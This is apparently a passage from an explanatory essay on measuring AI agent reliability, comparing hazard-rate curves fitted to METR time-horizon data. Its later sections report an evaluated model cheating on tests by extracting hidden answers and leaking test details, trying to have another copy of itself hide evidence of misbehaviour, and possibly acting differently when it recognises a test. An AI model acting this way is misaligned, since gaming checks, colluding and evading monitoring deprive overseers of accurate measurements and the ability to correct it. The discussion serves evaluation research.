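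If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents and judged that they matched the data about as well overall as the log-logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, and an exponential curve implies about 0.32, a difference he considered within the margin of error. He added that a lower hazard rate in each new generation of agents would explain why both horizons had doubled about every seven months. But any curve that keeps its shape as agents improve would produce the same pattern, so the doubling is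 not evidence for a constant hazard rate in particular.

Ord noted that he had not done a formal statistical test and did not know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's suite, which contained only tasks that a program could score automatically. The people METR had timed did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord gave the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the prediction should be 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The human results are therefore further from a constant hazard than he thought.

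Ord suggested that the human curve might flatten because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or only because it averages over people of different ability. In a footnote, he pointed out that averaging over tasks of different difficulty could flatten the agents' curves in the same way.

### A prediction that failed

In December 2025 METR published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer Anthropic model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite of 170 tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes. At a constant hazard, the agent would fail on 6% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve gives a failure rate of 20%.

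METR derived both figures from a fitted log-logistic curve, but the choice of curve could explain only a small part of the gap. A log-logistic curve with the same height and slope as the constant-hazard curve at the 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 106 minutes, still about four times the published figure.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change with task length:

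S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and κ was below 1 for every model he tested. These results persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard model in February 2026. He concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

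Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ, close to the human value, because the gap between its two horizons was wide. He was still puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. A Weibull curve through the two horizons from the original suite has a κ of 0.48. Ord suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to settle the question.

The three curves give very different forecasts for Opus 4.5:

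| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 10% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.48 | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 29% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 33% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves pass through the same two points and are hard to tell apart with the available data. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. But their predictions differ at very high reliability, which is what most users need. In Hamilton's fits, according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

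Results from real work also contradict a constant hazard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the rate for the longer tasks would be about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have put the second at 5%.

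### Why a flattening curve is ambiguous

This curve can arise if an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or if each task has a constant hazard rate but the rates differ between tasks. In the second case, most of the successes on long tasks come from tasks that are easy for their length. A program's average hazard rate falls during testing in a similar way when some faults are more frequent than others.

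OpenAI's figures suggest that such differences are large. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity in METR's suite when they used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI and compared this with the time it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls near the end of this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon greatly.

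Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that even a precisely measured success curve is not enough to determine whether agents fail at a constant rate within a task. Any log-logistic curve with β no greater than 1 can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It can also come from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

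### Repeated runs of the same task

Running an agent several times on each task shows how much the tasks differ. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant hazard, GPT-5's chance of success on these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. Six runs would then all succeed or all fail on only 3% to 7% of tasks, rather than the roughly two-thirds that METR found.

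Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. If human time alone determined the chance of success, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

Repeated runs can also help to show whether the hazard changes within a task. Zhao assumed that each task has its own difficulty, Z, and that the agent completes it with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The exponent k plays the same role as κ but for a single task. Two independent runs of the task both succeed with probability

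exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same Z. Averaging over all the tasks gives

P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

where P₂(t) is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. With a constant hazard, an agent is therefore as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If k is 2, so that the hazard rises, the equivalent single task lasts 1.41 hours. If k is 0.5, so that it falls, the equivalent task lasts four hours.

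Zhao applied this to METR's public records and found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling hazard. When he compared runs from different batches on the original suite, the 95% intervals for k lay entirely above 1 for all five leading models, which suggests a rising hazard. The same was true of three of the five leading models on METR's newer suite of 228 tasks. But when he compared all pairs of runs on the newer suite and kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely above 1.

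These results depend on the strong assumptions that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks and that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. If the second assumption is wrong, k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. The work is an unreviewed preprint, and Zhao disclosed that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. It is more convincing as an argument that METR's curve cannot show a falling hazard than as evidence that the hazard rises.

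Separating the explanations would take an experiment in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths, many times each. For example, researchers could ask an agent to complete the first quarter of a programming project, then the first half, then all of it. Zhao also suggested planting errors to see whether agents recover from them. Researchers could also record when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for episodes of up to 20 steps. Its statistical model gives every step its own baseline hazard, so the hazard can rise or fall, though the model measures time in steps instead of human time.

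### Counting runs and counting tasks

A test shows less about reliability when repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result. Suppose an agent attempts each of the 228 tasks six times and succeeds in all 1,368 runs. If the runs were independent draws from the operational profile, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 0.002. But if each task always succeeds or always fails, the five extra runs of each task add no information, and the bound is 0.013. The tasks also belong to 79 families of related tasks whose members tend to succeed or fail together. If each family counts as one draw, the bound rises to about 0.037.

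This agreement seems to come mainly from the tasks themselves. Runs launched together might also agree because they shared a faulty server, so Zhao checked whether they agreed more than runs of the same task launched at different times. He found no clear difference, although the test could easily have missed a modest one.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent with a 50% success rate might always complete the same half of its tasks, while another might have a 50% chance of completing each task. A user can learn to give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but can't predict which tasks the second will complete. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore reports consistency, predictability and robustness separately, and compares trends in reliability with trends in accuracy.

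Requiring several successes in a row measures consistency as well as success. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The result agrees with Zhao's estimates but is not independent confirmation, because both use the same METR data.

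### When cheating counts as success

All of these curves depend on what METR counts as a failure. In June 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

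| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that had the most influence on the result. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It already regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, because its suite has too few tasks of that length.

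Counting cheating as failure seems right for a user who wants the task done as instructed. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a failure rate measured with one set of instructions may not apply to another, even if the tasks are the same.

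The scoring programs can be too generous even without cheating. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that agents can handle in real companies. OpenAI's figures give this some support. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, well below the 11.3 hours that METR calculated under its strictest scoring. But OpenAI's mix of tasks is different, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of work rather than the standard of success.

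METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer and more open-ended tasks therefore raise the same difficulty that Rushby met with expert systems, where the number of failures counted depended on who was judging.

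### More computation per task

A language model can use more processor time on a task by reasoning at length, checking its work or starting again. If this helps, more running time means fewer failures per task, as it did for the route planner when it had time to spare.

Reasoning before answering appears to lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before answering. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, whereas METR's horizons for leading agents run to several hours. The questions were different and METR's agents also had tools, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

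METR limits how much text an agent can generate and how long it can run, and checks afterwards that the allowance was large enough. Without that check, the failures would include some that a larger allowance would remove, like the route planner's missed deadlines.

Failures per processor hour would be a misleading measure for such an agent. If it used 10 minutes of processor time per task and failed half its tasks, it would have 3 failures per processor hour. If it used 40 minutes per task and failed 30% of them, it would have 0.45. The hourly rate would fall by 85% but the rate per task by only 40%, because the agent would also attempt fewer tasks per hour.

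Extra attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. On about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR saw no success in six runs, so six attempts could solve at most about two-thirds of these tasks. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of them. The user would also need some way to recognize the correct answer.

### Models that recognize a test

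Testing with inputs from the operational profile works only if a program responds to an input the same way in testing and in use. Conventional programs generally do, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial file name or a visible scoring program, and behave differently. Researchers consider this part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

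METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR did not estimate how much recognizing a test changed the model's failure rate.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model breaks its instructions on 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never on those it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes 97% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.0003 per task, and it has a 41% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without a failure. From that failure-free result, engineers would calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.001, a tenth of the true rate in use.

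Recognizing a test can also bias the results in the opposite direction. A model that notices a scoring program may try to exploit it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and so cheat more often in tests than in ordinary work, where there may be nothing to exploit. Engineers cannot correct a test result even roughly unless they know which effect is stronger.

Records from real use avoid some of this problem, and OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed incidents of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It warned that future models that showed much less of it might have learned to evade the monitoring, and that outside testers could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.
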